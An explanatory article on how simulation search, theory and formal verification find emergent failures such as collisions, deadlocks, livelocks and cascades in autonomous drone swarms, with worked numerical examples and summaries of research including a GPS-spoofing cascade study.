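# Searching simulations for emergent failures in autonomous drone swarms

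## Drone swarms, emergent failures and how simulation looks for them

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate largely among themselves, so an operator can give one order to the whole group instead of steering each aircraft. Armed forces want swarms for scouting and attack. Civilian developers are considering them for search and rescue and for dealing with wildfires and crop disease. The GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, covers swarms ranging from three drones to thousands.

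GAO also counts aerial light shows as a simple kind of swarm mission, but they fall outside the definition above. In a typical show, planners compute every flight path on the ground, and each drone follows its own timed path without needing information about the drone beside it. If a gust pushes one drone off course, its neighbours carry on with the plan. Drones in a swarm react to their neighbours, which makes the group useful but also exposes it to failures that no single aircraft has.

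### How a swarm coordinates

One central computer could coordinate the whole swarm. Phadke, Medrano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing UAV Swarm Experiments* that this makes decisions efficient, but the swarm then depends on one machine. Distributing the decisions among the aircraft removes that weakness but makes the aircraft harder to coordinate.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes decentralised control as a loop that every drone repeats throughout the flight. The drone reads its own position and velocity from its sensors, sends them to the others and receives theirs. It then computes how far away the others are and how fast they are moving relative to it, and uses the results to calculate its next command. The command balances several velocity components. One points at the destination, another pushes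 the drone away from neighbours and obstacles, and another pulls it back towards the group. The designers choose how much weight each component gets. *SwarmLab* (Soria, Schiano and Floreano, 2020) presents a simulator in which each drone steers only by its neighbours, defined as either every drone within a set radius or a set number of the nearest ones.

Agents (the individual vehicles in a swarm, real or simulated) usually share at least their position and velocity. Swarms with more complicated jobs may also exchange task claims, messages by which one drone takes on a task, such as searching a particular building, so that the others leave it alone. Armed or scouting swarms may exchange target tracks, which are running estimates of what an object is, where it is and how it is moving. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* distinguishes a swarm from a mass launch by whether the drones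 can fly without continuous human steering and identify targets autonomously. Drones could pass this test without ever exchanging a message, but the article rates drones that share what they learn about a defender as far more lethal. Drones share information over radio links with limited capacity, on which messages arrive late or not at all, so each drone acts on a slightly old and incomplete picture of the others.

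### Four families of failure

An emergent failure arises from interaction among agents and does not appear when each agent flies alone. Such failures are hard to design out because engineers program individual vehicles but want a result from the group. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), they often achieve that result by trial and error. In the swarm example in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), engineers can specify one robot in the conventional way, but they do not program the swarm's overall behaviour directly. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) also describes the difficulty of designing individual controllers that guarantee a required global behaviour. For weapons, the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

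The simplest emergent failure is a collision. For example, two survey drones might finish neighbouring strips of a field at the same moment, turn towards each other and crash.

In a deadlock, agents stop and wait for one another indefinitely, as when two drones meet at a doorway and each waits for the other to go first. In a livelock, they keep moving to avoid one another but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, noticed that five simulated ground robots fetching items in a cloakroom were more often avoiding something than doing their work, which is a warning sign of livelock.

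In a cascade, one agent's fault or wrong information causes other agents to fail or miscoordinate. Yao and colleagues produced one in a simulation of five drones using a published flocking algorithm that other researchers had already flown on 30 real aircraft. Drone 5 was due to pass an obstacle on the right. Yao's team fed drone 4 a false GPS position, which made it drift to the right. As the gap between the two drones widened, the part of the algorithm that holds the group together pulled drone 5 after drone 4. That pull outweighed the push away from the obstacle, and drone 5 flew into it. Drone 4 hit nothing. The attack worked with position errors of 5 and 10 metres, and most defences built for single drones ignore errors below 10 metres because they look like ordinary GPS inaccuracy. The families of failure overlap, since this cascade ended in a collision.

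An unintended engagement is a real or simulated attack on a target that the operators did not mean the swarm to attack. The Department of Defense applies the term to any use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and includes unacceptable collateral damage. That definition dates from January 2023 and may change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions. In an invented example, one drone mislabels a bus as a missile launcher and shares the track. Two others pass it on, the software counts the copies as independent sightings, and the swarm attacks the bus because three drones seem to have confirmed the target.

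### Four drones and one crossing

In a simple example, four drones start 50 metres from a common centre point, to its north, east, south and west, all at the same height. Each has orders to fly straight across to the opposite side at 5 metres per second. If they fly one at a time, each drone passes the centre after 10 seconds and arrives after 20. If all four start at once, they reach the centre together after 10 seconds and collide.

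Testing one drone at a time cannot reveal this kind of failure, because no individual drone has a defect. The danger depends on the distance between two drones, which does not exist when only one is flying. If the drones carry software for avoiding each other, a solo flight does not test how it responds to another drone.

Suppose the engineers then make each drone keep to the right of oncoming traffic and give way to anything coming from the right, as drivers in much of the world do at an unmarked crossroads. Any two or three of the drones get through, because at least one of them always has nobody on its right. When all four arrive together, each has another drone on its right, so all four hover indefinitely. The new rule has replaced a collision with a deadlock, which tests with three or fewer drones would have missed. If each drone instead backs off 5 metres and tries again, four identical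 drones may keep retreating and returning in step, which is called a livelock.

### The search loop

Starting positions, winds, delays, lost messages and numbers of drones combine into far more situations than anyone can simulate. The set of all these situations is called the state space. Simulation search automatically chooses which scenarios to simulate next, with the aim of finding failures sooner than random trials would. A program chooses a scenario's parameters, runs the simulation, computes a failure score and uses that score to choose the next parameters, until it finds a failure or runs out of time. The failure score measures how close a run came to failure; for collisions, the smallest distance between any two drones often works. Fuzzing is the kind of simulation search that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the alterations that bring the system closer to failure.

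A small example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. It uses only the north and east drones from the crossing, without any avoidance software. The planners delay the east drone by 4 seconds to keep the two apart. Each drone is 0.6 metres across, so they collide if their centres come within 0.6 metres of each other. A wind from the east is a tailwind for the east drone and adds directly to its speed, while the north drone is assumed to correct for the sideways push without slowing down. The program has to find a wind that makes the drones collide despite the delay.

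| Run | Wind (m/s) | Smallest separation (m) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | Try a stronger wind |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7 | Separation has fallen; go on |
| 3 | 4 | 1.9 | Still falling; go on |
| 4 | 6 | 6.6 | Separation has risen; go back and try 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.1 | Lower than at 2 or 4; try between 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Collision |

Either drone alone would pass its test in all six winds. The two collide only in winds between about 3.1 and 3.5 metres per second, so a wind picked at random between 0 and 6 would cause a collision about one time in fifteen. The program found the collision in six runs because it had a distance to work with. If the first five runs had returned only "no collision", it would not have known which way to change the wind. Real searches vary many parameters at once, and their scores rarely fall as smoothly as this one, but guided search can still do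 better than random choices. In five-drone missions with a 10-metre GPS error, Yao and colleagues found a failure in 49% of missions with guided search and in 8% with random choices.

A search finds only the kinds of failure that its score measures. In the four-drone deadlock, the aircraft hover at a safe distance from one another, so a score based on the smallest separation would miss the problem. A useful score would be the time since any drone last got closer to its destination. Some measures that work well for reporting are also poor guides for a search. The collision metric of Soria and colleagues, for example, counts pairs of drones that are closer than the collision distance, so it doesn't change until two drones have already collided.

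A search can also miss failures that exist. The first search tool that Yao and colleagues built found none in a second flocking algorithm. After they redesigned how the tool picked drones and adjusted the attack, it found failures in that algorithm too.

### How closely the simulation matches the drone

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the vehicle, its sensors, its software and its radio links. The simplest models treat a drone as a moving point with a position and a velocity. More faithful models include a quadcopter's tilt, thrust and inertia, but take more computation. When Soria and colleagues simulated 64 drones under one algorithm, the point model took about half the duration of the simulated flight to run, and the full quadcopter model took 4.6 times the duration. The same computer could therefore search roughly nine times as many scenarios in the same time with the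 point model. Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the real vehicle's control software with simulated sensors and physics, so it can reveal errors in the flight code.

A simulation can be detailed in one part and simplified in another, for example by modeling every rotor but delivering each radio message instantly. Soria and colleagues left noise and delays to future work on SwarmLab, the simulator in which Yao and colleagues later ran their searches. In the cascade described above, the radio link accurately transmitted a false position, so the failure did not require any message to be late or lost.

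The cloakroom robots are a rare case of one swarm studied at several levels of fidelity. Abeywickrama and colleagues set a rule that no robot may enter a zone in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one that used the robots' own code, and 5 with real robots. They also fed the simulation data into a mathematical model and checked the rule there. The robots broke the rule at every level. The detailed simulation therefore predicted the failure correctly, but it was unreliable about the extent. In 200-second trials, a robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in that simulation and 73 seconds in reality. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the robots wander at random and there were only 15 of these runs.

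### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can prove that certain rules always lead to deadlock, or never do, in every case that meets its assumptions. Formal verification uses software to check every state of a simplified model, but the number of states grows very quickly as interacting agents are added. The choice of method depends on the requirement. *AERoS* (2023), which describes a process for assuring the safety of robot swarms, suggests simulation or physical tests for a faulty motor, because the motion of a bad wheel is hard to capture in a formal model. It suggests a probabilistic model for questions such as how long robots stay in one state.

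Simulation can prove that a failure exists in the simulated swarm, and engineers can trace its cause from a recorded run, but further failures may remain undetected. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge testing and simulation insufficient on their own for certifying autonomous robots. Experiments that inject faults or add an opponent show how far problems spread from a chosen starting point, but not how often that starting point occurs in real operation.

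Researchers also test the simulators themselves to judge how far to trust their results. They swap one radio model for another, or repeat a run with identical inputs, and check whether the failure recurs. Live trials, such as the US Navy's swarm research and the OFFSET programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, add real radios, airframes and weather. But they are expensive, so few are run, and they can easily miss a rare failure.

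## What theory says about deadlock, livelock and oscillation

In the four-drone crossing, a right-of-way rule prevented a collision but caused a deadlock. Theorists have found the same problem in each of the main kinds of avoidance rule. A rule can keep every pair of drones safely apart and still stop them from reaching their destinations, and this always happens from some starting positions.

### How avoidance rules work

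Attraction and repulsion rules add up pulls and pushes, like the flocking control described earlier. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) gives exact numbers for one such rule. In this simulator, a language model turns typed orders, such as "Form a circle", into a target position for each drone. Twenty times a second, the program computes a pull on each drone towards its target, equal to 1 metre per second for every metre of distance. If a neighbour comes within 0.8 metres, the program adds a push directly away from it, which starts at zero and grows by 2 metres per second for every metre the neighbour comes closer. The program caps the total at 0.5 metres per second. The drone stops wherever the pull and pushes cancel out, even if it has not reached its target.

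A drone following a velocity-based rule uses predicted paths to choose its next velocity. It assumes that its neighbours will hold their present course, and rules out any velocity that would bring it too close to one of them in the next few seconds. From the rest, it picks the one nearest to the velocity that would take it straight to its goal. In a crowd, the only safe choice may be to hover or fly away from the goal.

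An early rule of this kind, called velocity obstacles, could also make robots oscillate. Two robots swerve to avoid each other, both find their old courses clear, and both turn back onto a collision course. Under a later version, reciprocal velocity obstacles, each robot makes only its share of the correction. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) credits the later version with removing these oscillations, but cites simulations in which robots using velocity-based rules still deadlocked in symmetric situations.

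A safety filter changes another program's steering commands only when they are unsafe. Grover and colleagues study filters built on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach a neighbour. The limit is γ(d² − D²)/4d, where d is the distance between the two, D is the required safety distance, and γ is a setting that determines how late the robot may slow down. With γ = 1 per second and D = 2 metres, a robot may approach at up to 2.4 metres per second from 10 metres away, at up to 0.75 from 4 metres, and not at all from 2 metres. Among the velocities that respect the limit for every neighbour, the filter picks the one closest to the original command, so it puts keeping the distance ahead of reaching the goal.

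### A standoff between two drones

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, each with its goal behind the other. Each drone is pulled towards its goal at 1 metre per second and repelled from the other drone at 4/d² metres per second, where d is the distance between them in metres. At 10 metres the repulsion is 0.04 metres per second, so each drone advances at 0.96 metres per second. At 2 metres the repulsion is 4/2² = 1 metre per second, which cancels the pull, and both drones stop. If a gust pushes them closer together or further apart, they return to 2 metres, because the repulsion is stronger than the pull at shorter distances and weaker at longer ones.

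A gust from the side has the opposite effect. Suppose it moves each drone 10 centimetres to its own left while the goals are still 10 metres away. The line between the drones slants slightly, so the repulsion pushes each one further left at about 0.1 metres per second. The pull towards the goal also slants, but it moves each drone back at only 0.01 metres per second. The offset grows, at first by a factor of about 2.5 every second, and the drones slide around each other. About three and a half seconds after the gust, they pass with 2.7 metres between them.

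Walls can remove this escape. If each wall repels the drones by the same 4/d² rule, a corridor narrower than about 5.2 metres pushes them back to the centre line faster than they push each other away from it. A small nudge then dies out, even though two small drones would have room to pass. In a crowd, neighbours on both sides have the same effect as walls.

Grover and colleagues proved that their safety filter leads to the same standoff. Two robots start on the line that joins their goals, and each must get past the other. At first both move freely towards their goals. The filter then starts to slow one robot, and later the other, until both stop at the safety distance. This happens however strongly each robot steers towards its goal, so giving the robots different settings does not prevent it. Three identical robots also stall if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and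 each has to cross to the far side. In these standoffs, as in the example above, the pull towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push from the other robots at the safety distance.

Two robots deadlock only when they are almost perfectly aligned. Grover's team could not line up two small wheeled robots accurately enough to produce a deadlock in the laboratory, so they started the pair in a deadlocked position. Three robots did deadlock in the laboratory, so ordinary sensor noise can't be relied on to prevent the problem. The number of possible deadlocks also rises steeply with the size of the group. The team classified deadlocks by which robots are at the safety distance from which others, and found 4 arrangements for three robots and 18 for four. Their formula for the minimum number of arrangements gives nearly two million for ten robots, although many of these differ only in which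 robot occupies which place.

### Ways out, and their limits

One remedy is to add a small sideways movement whenever the drones stop. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites earlier work that supports this for two robots. That work describes the deadlock as an unstable saddle, a balance that holds against some disturbances but not others, as in the example above. But Grover and colleagues warn that the filter takes over again after the nudge and can lead the robots back into the same deadlock. The nudge can also bring the robots too close together. Grover and colleagues instead detect the deadlock, rotate the robots around each other at the safety distance until they have swapped places, and then let them continue. They proved that this works for two robots and tested it on two and three.

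Other designs assign priority in advance. The controller of Rostomyan and colleagues gives each pair of robots unequal preferences for yielding. If one robot has priority over all the others, the controller always commands at least one robot to move, so they cannot all stand still before the crossing. The order can still change. In one simulation, the robot with priority broke down 10 metres from the crossing, and the other robot went first. However, one central computer issues all the commands, the robots follow straight corridors, and the simulations include only two robots.

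In *LiveNet* (2024), each robot decides for itself whether to yield. It checks whether its path crosses another's and estimates when both will reach that point. The robot expected to arrive earlier goes first, and the other yields. This rule doesn't determine which goes first when the arrival times are equal, as they are for the four drones at the crossing.

These methods aim at liveness, which *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) defines as the ability to reach a destination quickly, without large detours or gridlock. The paper reports many randomised simulations of agents that could not communicate. Agents that calculated only their own movements did worse on liveness than agents whose calculations included everyone's. One decentralised method, in which each agent predicts the others' movements and corrects the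 predictions by observation, did as well as a central controller. A swarm can therefore avoid gridlock without a central computer, but its drones need to predict each other's movements reasonably well.

### Oscillation from old information

The deadlock proofs concern robots that stop. Grover and colleagues left out livelock because they saw no oscillation in their simulations. But in their model every robot has the current positions of the others, whereas real drones often rely on outdated radio messages.

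A simple equation shows the effect of the delay. Let x be the error in the gap between a drone and its neighbour, in metres. The drone corrects the error at a rate k, but its information is τ seconds old:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the error changes. With fresh information, the error would shrink to zero. With a delay, the drone keeps correcting an error it has already removed, so it overshoots. The swings die out if kτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is more. Exactly at the threshold, x(t) = cos(kt) solves the equation, so the error keeps swinging at a constant size, with a period of four times the delay.

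Suppose k is 2 per second and the gap has been 1 metre too wide for some time. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, kτ is 1, and the drone closes the gap, overshoots by 0.5 metres, swings back by 0.24 metres and settles. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, kτ is 1.6. The first overshoot is 1.10 metres, larger than the original error, and the next swing is 1.13 metres. If the intended gap is only a little over a metre, the first overshoot may cause a collision. Halving k would make the 0.8-second delay harmless, but the drone would also respond more slowly to a real change in the gap.

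Real drones are harder to stabilise because they also need time to change speed. In *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013) modelled drones that took about a second to approach a commanded velocity and exchanged messages with delays of up to 2 seconds. They considered delay and limited radio range the greatest dangers to stability, because both are hard to measure and can change at random. To damp the oscillations, they added a rule that makes each drone match its neighbours' velocities, most strongly at close range. They tested the algorithm on real quadcopters. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes other precautions, such as forces that change smoothly and some slack in the preferred distance between drones. Its simulator was designed largely to study delays.

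Delay can also change the behaviour of a whole swarm. Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms*, studied delays that make swarms rotate. They found that this rotation is often bistable with another pattern, such as ordinary flocking, so a swarm with the same settings can settle into either, depending on how it starts. Engineers who always test from one starting arrangement can therefore miss the unwanted pattern, however often they repeat the test.

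### Avoidance rules in recent simulations and flights

In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, Horaira (2026) ran tens of thousands of simulations in which drones had to arrange themselves into a picture without a central planner. Most runs used 34 drones and 34 places. At every time step, each drone broadcast its position and a table showing which drones had claimed which places. In the hardest of four settings, half the messages were lost, the radio range was only ten times a drone's radius, and each drone's map covered just part of the picture.

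The simulator removed drones without informing the others, so the survivors could detect a loss only from missing messages. Surviving drones renewed their claims at every step, while the claims of lost drones faded with a half-life of about 18 steps in the main configuration, after which survivors could take over the empty places. A shorter half-life would speed up repairs, but drones with a bad radio link would more often be mistaken for lost ones.

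At normal difficulty, Horaira's simulator removed half the swarm. In 96% of runs, the survivors refilled at least 90% of the most important places within 400 steps. The median recovery took 186 steps, compared with 27 for a central planner with complete information. A rival method whose claims fade in the same way took 128, so fading explains only part of the delay.

A separate safety filter kept the drones apart. For each neighbour within sensing range, a drone had to stay on its own side of the line halfway between them, and back from that line by its own radius plus an allowance for random movement. If both drones keep to these limits, they cannot touch. Horaira proved that this holds however many drones fail or join, provided that every drone always has a permitted position to move to. In a dense jam, a drone may have no permitted position, and the filter then picks the move that breaks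 the limits least.

Horaira tested four methods of assigning places at three noise levels, running each combination 60 times with the filter and 60 times without it. All 720 runs without the filter ended in collisions, and none of the 720 with it did. Across all the experiments, Horaira's own controller, with the filter, had overlaps in 5 of 21,088 runs. Each overlap lasted one or two steps and was less than 1% of a drone's diameter deep. Four occurred in jams of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth involved 34 drones at four times the normal noise. All five occurred where the proof stops applying, and random runs with small swarms at ordinary noise levels would probably have missed them.

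The safety filter made forming the picture 14–23% slower. A swarm could also avoid collisions and still fail its mission. In one rival method, claims never expired, so a single wrong claim could block a place permanently. This method completed the picture in only 5% of runs in the hardest setting, yet drones overlapped in only about 1% of its runs across all experiments. A test that checked only for collisions would therefore have passed nearly all of its runs.

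In Horaira's simple model, the drones move in two dimensions, act in step, sense nearby positions exactly, and face no wind. The simulator drops some messages but never delivers a direct message late, so these runs do not test the delay problem.

Shibu and colleagues tried two harder manoeuvres with ten simulated drones. In the swap test, every drone changed places with the one opposite, which sent them all through the centre at once. All ten reached their targets. In the convergence test, all ten received the same target point, and the smallest distance between drones briefly fell slightly below 0.8 metres. That test can show whether drones keep apart but not whether they arrive, because ten drones cannot occupy one point.

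The published formulas give reason for caution about both results. The push from a single neighbour cannot exceed 1.6 metres per second, but the pull towards the target grows with distance from it. Two drones that met exactly head-on with more than 1.6 metres still to fly would therefore keep closing until they hit. In the swap test, small misalignments and pushes from other neighbours presumably turned the drones aside. The simulator also gave the drones perfect position data. Shibu's team acknowledge that noise could weaken the avoidance and that drones can become trapped short of their goals in cluttered surroundings.

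*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) tested collision avoidance outdoors with eight quadcopters. Every half second, each drone calculates and broadcasts a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds, with a margin for GPS error. A drone brakes and hovers if another drone's box overlaps its own. To force collisions, the ground station ordered all the drones to the same point. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead.

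It did so even though each drone received only about 60% of the messages. If losses are independent, at least one of five messages in a row gets through 99% of the time, but radio links often fail for several seconds at once, which lowers that chance. In one flight the average delay was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, depending on the drone, and the longest delay in later flights was 2.8 seconds. The spacing rule with k = 2 would tolerate a constant delay equal to the average, but not one equal to the longest. The team had simulated the drones with an ideal radio network.

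After braking, the drones hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. Phillips and colleagues chose to let the drones deadlock until a person intervened rather than let them collide. Their flights are strong evidence that the method can prevent collisions under realistic radio conditions, but the flights did not test whether the swarm could resolve the conflict and continue by itself.

### Detecting a swarm that is stuck

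Blocked drones also caused problems in CCAST, one of the swarms in DARPA's OFFSET field exercises. A simulation test can find such cases only if it measures the drones' progress as well as their separation.

Deadlock is easier to detect. Grover and colleagues have each robot check whether its current command is below a small threshold while its distance to the goal is above another. If so, the robot may be in deadlock. The test should report a failure only if this condition lasts for a while, because a drone also stops briefly when it gives way.

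Speed alone does not reveal livelock, because the drones keep moving. The progress score from the four-drone example still works if only a new closest approach to the goal counts as progress. A test can report a problem when a drone has made no progress for, say, 30 seconds. This check also catches deadlock, which can then be distinguished from livelock by the drone's speed. Where a drone must fly around a building, the test should measure the remaining distance along the route, because the straight-line distance may grow during the detour. If drones can exchange tasks, the test should also count completed tasks. Otherwise it could miss two drones that keep swapping tasks and approaching their new goals without completing either task.

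Distance flown is a poor measure of progress. With one of Horaira's tuned configurations, drones that had already reached their places moved about twice as much while hovering as they did with the hand-set version. For oscillation, a test can compare successive peaks in the spacing error between neighbours and flag growing peaks before any collision occurs.

The hardest choice is how long to wait before deciding that a drone is stuck or a run has failed. Horaira uses several limits. A drone blocked for more than six steps moves sideways for 14 steps to break a face-to-face deadlock. If it makes no progress for much longer, up to 300 steps in one configuration, it gives up its place and avoids it for another 150 steps. A formation run counts as a failure if the picture is incomplete after 1,500 steps. In one set of 120 runs in the hardest setting, 96 finished within 800 steps and another 21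 finished between 800 and 1,500, so a limit of 800 would have counted those 21 as failures.

A swarm that is still moving when a simulation reaches its time limit might have finished later. In a simulation without randomness, the swarm will never finish if the complete state of the swarm and its software repeats exactly before the mission is finished, because the same sequence will then repeat forever. With noise or random message loss, the test can show only that the swarm made no progress within the time allowed.

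## What counting and formal proof say about coverage

A test detects a deadlock only if a run reaches it, so engineers need a way to judge how much their tests have missed.

### How the state space grows

In an airspace divided into 100 cells, one drone has 100 possible positions, two have 10,000 joint positions, and ten have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. A computer that checked a million of these every second would need about three million years. If the drones are identical, it doesn't matter which drone is in which cell, so the computer can treat all 3,628,800 ways of swapping ten drones as one arrangement. With at most one drone per cell, about 1.7 × 10¹³ arrangements remain, which would take about 200 days to check.

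If each drone can also be in one of four modes (searching, returning, avoiding or waiting), the 10²⁰ joint positions become about 10²⁶ joint states. Lost messages add more possibilities. When ten drones each broadcast to the other nine, each of the 90 deliveries can succeed or fail, so a single round of messages has 2⁹⁰ possible outcomes, about 10²⁷. A simulator with a perfect radio link allows only one. The same number of runs then covers a larger share of the state space, but only because the simulator leaves out message failures that real drones will encounter.

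Timing has a similar effect. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues counted the states of a simplified swarm on a square grid. Each robot faces one of four directions and is in one of two modes, so r robots on an n × n grid have (n × n × 4 × 2)^r states. Two robots on a 5 × 5 grid have 40,000 states. Three robots on an 8 × 8 grid have 134 million if they all move at once. If they take turns in an order that changes from round to round, the model must also record whose turn it is, which raises the total to 2.8 billion.

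How hard a failure is to find depends on how much of the state space it occupies, not just on the size of that space. At least two drones share a cell in about 37% of the 10²⁰ joint positions, so random placement would soon produce a collision. If a failure needs four particular drones in four particular cells, and the other six can be anywhere, it occurs in one position in 100 million. A failure that needs all ten drones in particular cells occurs in only one of the 10²⁰ positions.

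The number of drone pairs grows much more slowly than the number of states. A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so 50 drones have 1,225 pairs and 250 drones have 31,125, about 25 times as many.

### What a clean set of runs proves

Random trials can put an upper limit on the failure rate while visiting only a tiny part of the state space. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent runs produce no failure is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so after N runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases.

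After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 missions. A swarm that flew ten missions a day could still fail about once every 100 days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs, far more than live trials can usually provide. In outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues, the system detected all 140 forced collisions. Even if those cases were independent, the system could still miss about 2% of forced collisions.

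The bound applies only to the mix of scenarios from which the runs were drawn. The two drones in the earlier wind example collide in winds between about 3.1 and 3.5 metres per second. If engineers drew 3,000 winds at random between 0 and 3 metres per second, no run would end in a collision. The bound of one in 1,000 would be correct for those winds but far too low for a site where the wind often reaches 3.3. The same problem arises if the simulated radio loses fewer messages than the real one.

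A guided search does not produce a failure rate, because it deliberately picks scenarios that are more likely to fail. Yao and colleagues' guided and random searches, described earlier, succeeded in 49% and 8% of missions. The team also tried two half-guided searches on the same swarm. One chose the drones at random but optimised the false GPS signal, and succeeded in 5% of missions. The other optimised the choice of drones but used a random signal, and succeeded in 12%. The swarm was equally vulnerable each time, so these percentages measure how good each search was. The 3/N rule also does not apply to a guided search that finds no failures, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones.

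Importance sampling can estimate a real-world failure rate from a deliberately biased set of simulated runs. Suppose severe gusts occur in one mission in 1,000, but a program includes them in 500 of its 1,000 runs. Each gusty run then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a run. If 50 gusty runs fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. The calculation requires the probability that each scenario occurs in reality and the probability that the program chooses it. A fuzzer that keeps altering its most promising input usually doesn't provide either probability.

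In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out that earlier forms of importance sampling do not scale to large state spaces and long runs, and swarms have both. Their method estimated failure probability more accurately than the earlier ones on four simulated systems.

Searches can also keep finding the same failure. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), methods that look for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a commercial self-driving truck system in which random sampling had found no failures. Adaptive stress testing, a search method, found some in very few runs, but they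 tended to follow one pattern. A second method needed more computation but found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. Engineers who used only the first method could fix the one pattern it found, find no more failures with it, and still have the others in their system.

### Checking every state of a model

Model checking is a form of formal verification. An engineer supplies a finite model of the swarm and a rule the swarm must obey. A program then follows every possible sequence of states in the model and either confirms the rule or returns a sequence that breaks it.

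Dixon and colleagues applied this method to the alpha algorithm, which keeps a group of wheeled robots together using only radio contact. Each robot drives forward and counts the neighbours within radio range. If there are too few, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns left or right at random so the group does not collapse into one spot. The rule was that no robot may lose contact forever.

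The rule held on every grid from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 when two robots moved at the same time, but it failed with three. In one failure, two robots drive north together while the third drives south. The third loses contact after one step and turns round, but all three move at the same speed, so it follows the others forever without catching up. The pair never turns back, because each still has a neighbour. Dixon's team reproduced this kind of failure in an ordinary simulator, so a model checker can also supply scenarios for simulation tests. The flaw was already known, and a later version, the beta algorithm, had fixed it.

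The result depended on how the model handled timing. When the robots moved one at a time, even two robots broke the rule, because a robot that had just lost contact often had to wait for the other to move before it could react. Dixon's team had expected a model in which each robot runs at its own pace to be the most realistic, but they came to prefer simultaneous movement because the real robots move at almost the same speed and check their contacts several times per step. Deciding which of the model checker's results to trust therefore requires knowing how the real robots communicate.

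A proof also covers only the rule the engineer wrote down. If the rule requires each robot to stay in contact with at least one neighbour, a swarm of four could split into two pairs that drive apart forever without breaking it. Dixon and colleagues noticed this weakness but tested no more than three robots, so it did not affect their results.

### Proofs for every swarm size

Checking a model that tracks each robot separately quickly becomes impractical as robots are added. Dixon's team needed less than a second to check two robots moving simultaneously, but more than an hour for three on a 6 × 6 grid. One remedy is to record only how many robots are in each state. Abeywickrama and colleagues did this for their cloakroom robots, which had six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding an obstacle during each of these. Fifty such robots have about 8 × 10³⁸ joint states if the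 model tracks each one, but only 3,478,761 if it tracks the counts.

Counting works best when there are many agents and few states. It helps less when position matters, as with the ten drones and their 1.7 × 10¹³ arrangements. For some simple systems of identical agents, however, counting makes it possible to answer questions about every group size, according to *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020).

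Parameterised verification tries to prove that a rule holds for swarms of every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, keep the few robots that the rule mentions and replace all the others with a single abstract agent. For each state, this agent records whether any of the replaced robots is in it, so the agent stays the same size however many robots it represents. If the rule holds in this reduced model, it holds for every swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the reduced model also allows some behaviour that no real swarm could produce.

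In that case their program looks for a cutoff, a swarm size whose result also applies to every larger swarm. For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, it found a cutoff of three. Two robots obeyed the contact rule but three broke it, so every larger swarm breaks it too. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. Checking individual sizes without a cutoff took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time for seven.

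Two years later, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio looked for the share of faulty robots that the alpha algorithm can tolerate. The healthy robots had to keep regaining contact even though faulty ones could steer the wrong way, miscount their neighbours or fail to change mode. The healthy robots did so in swarms of any size when one robot in four was faulty, but not when one in three was. The paper says the algorithm tolerates any share below 33%, but the two checks don't establish what happens between a quarter and a third.

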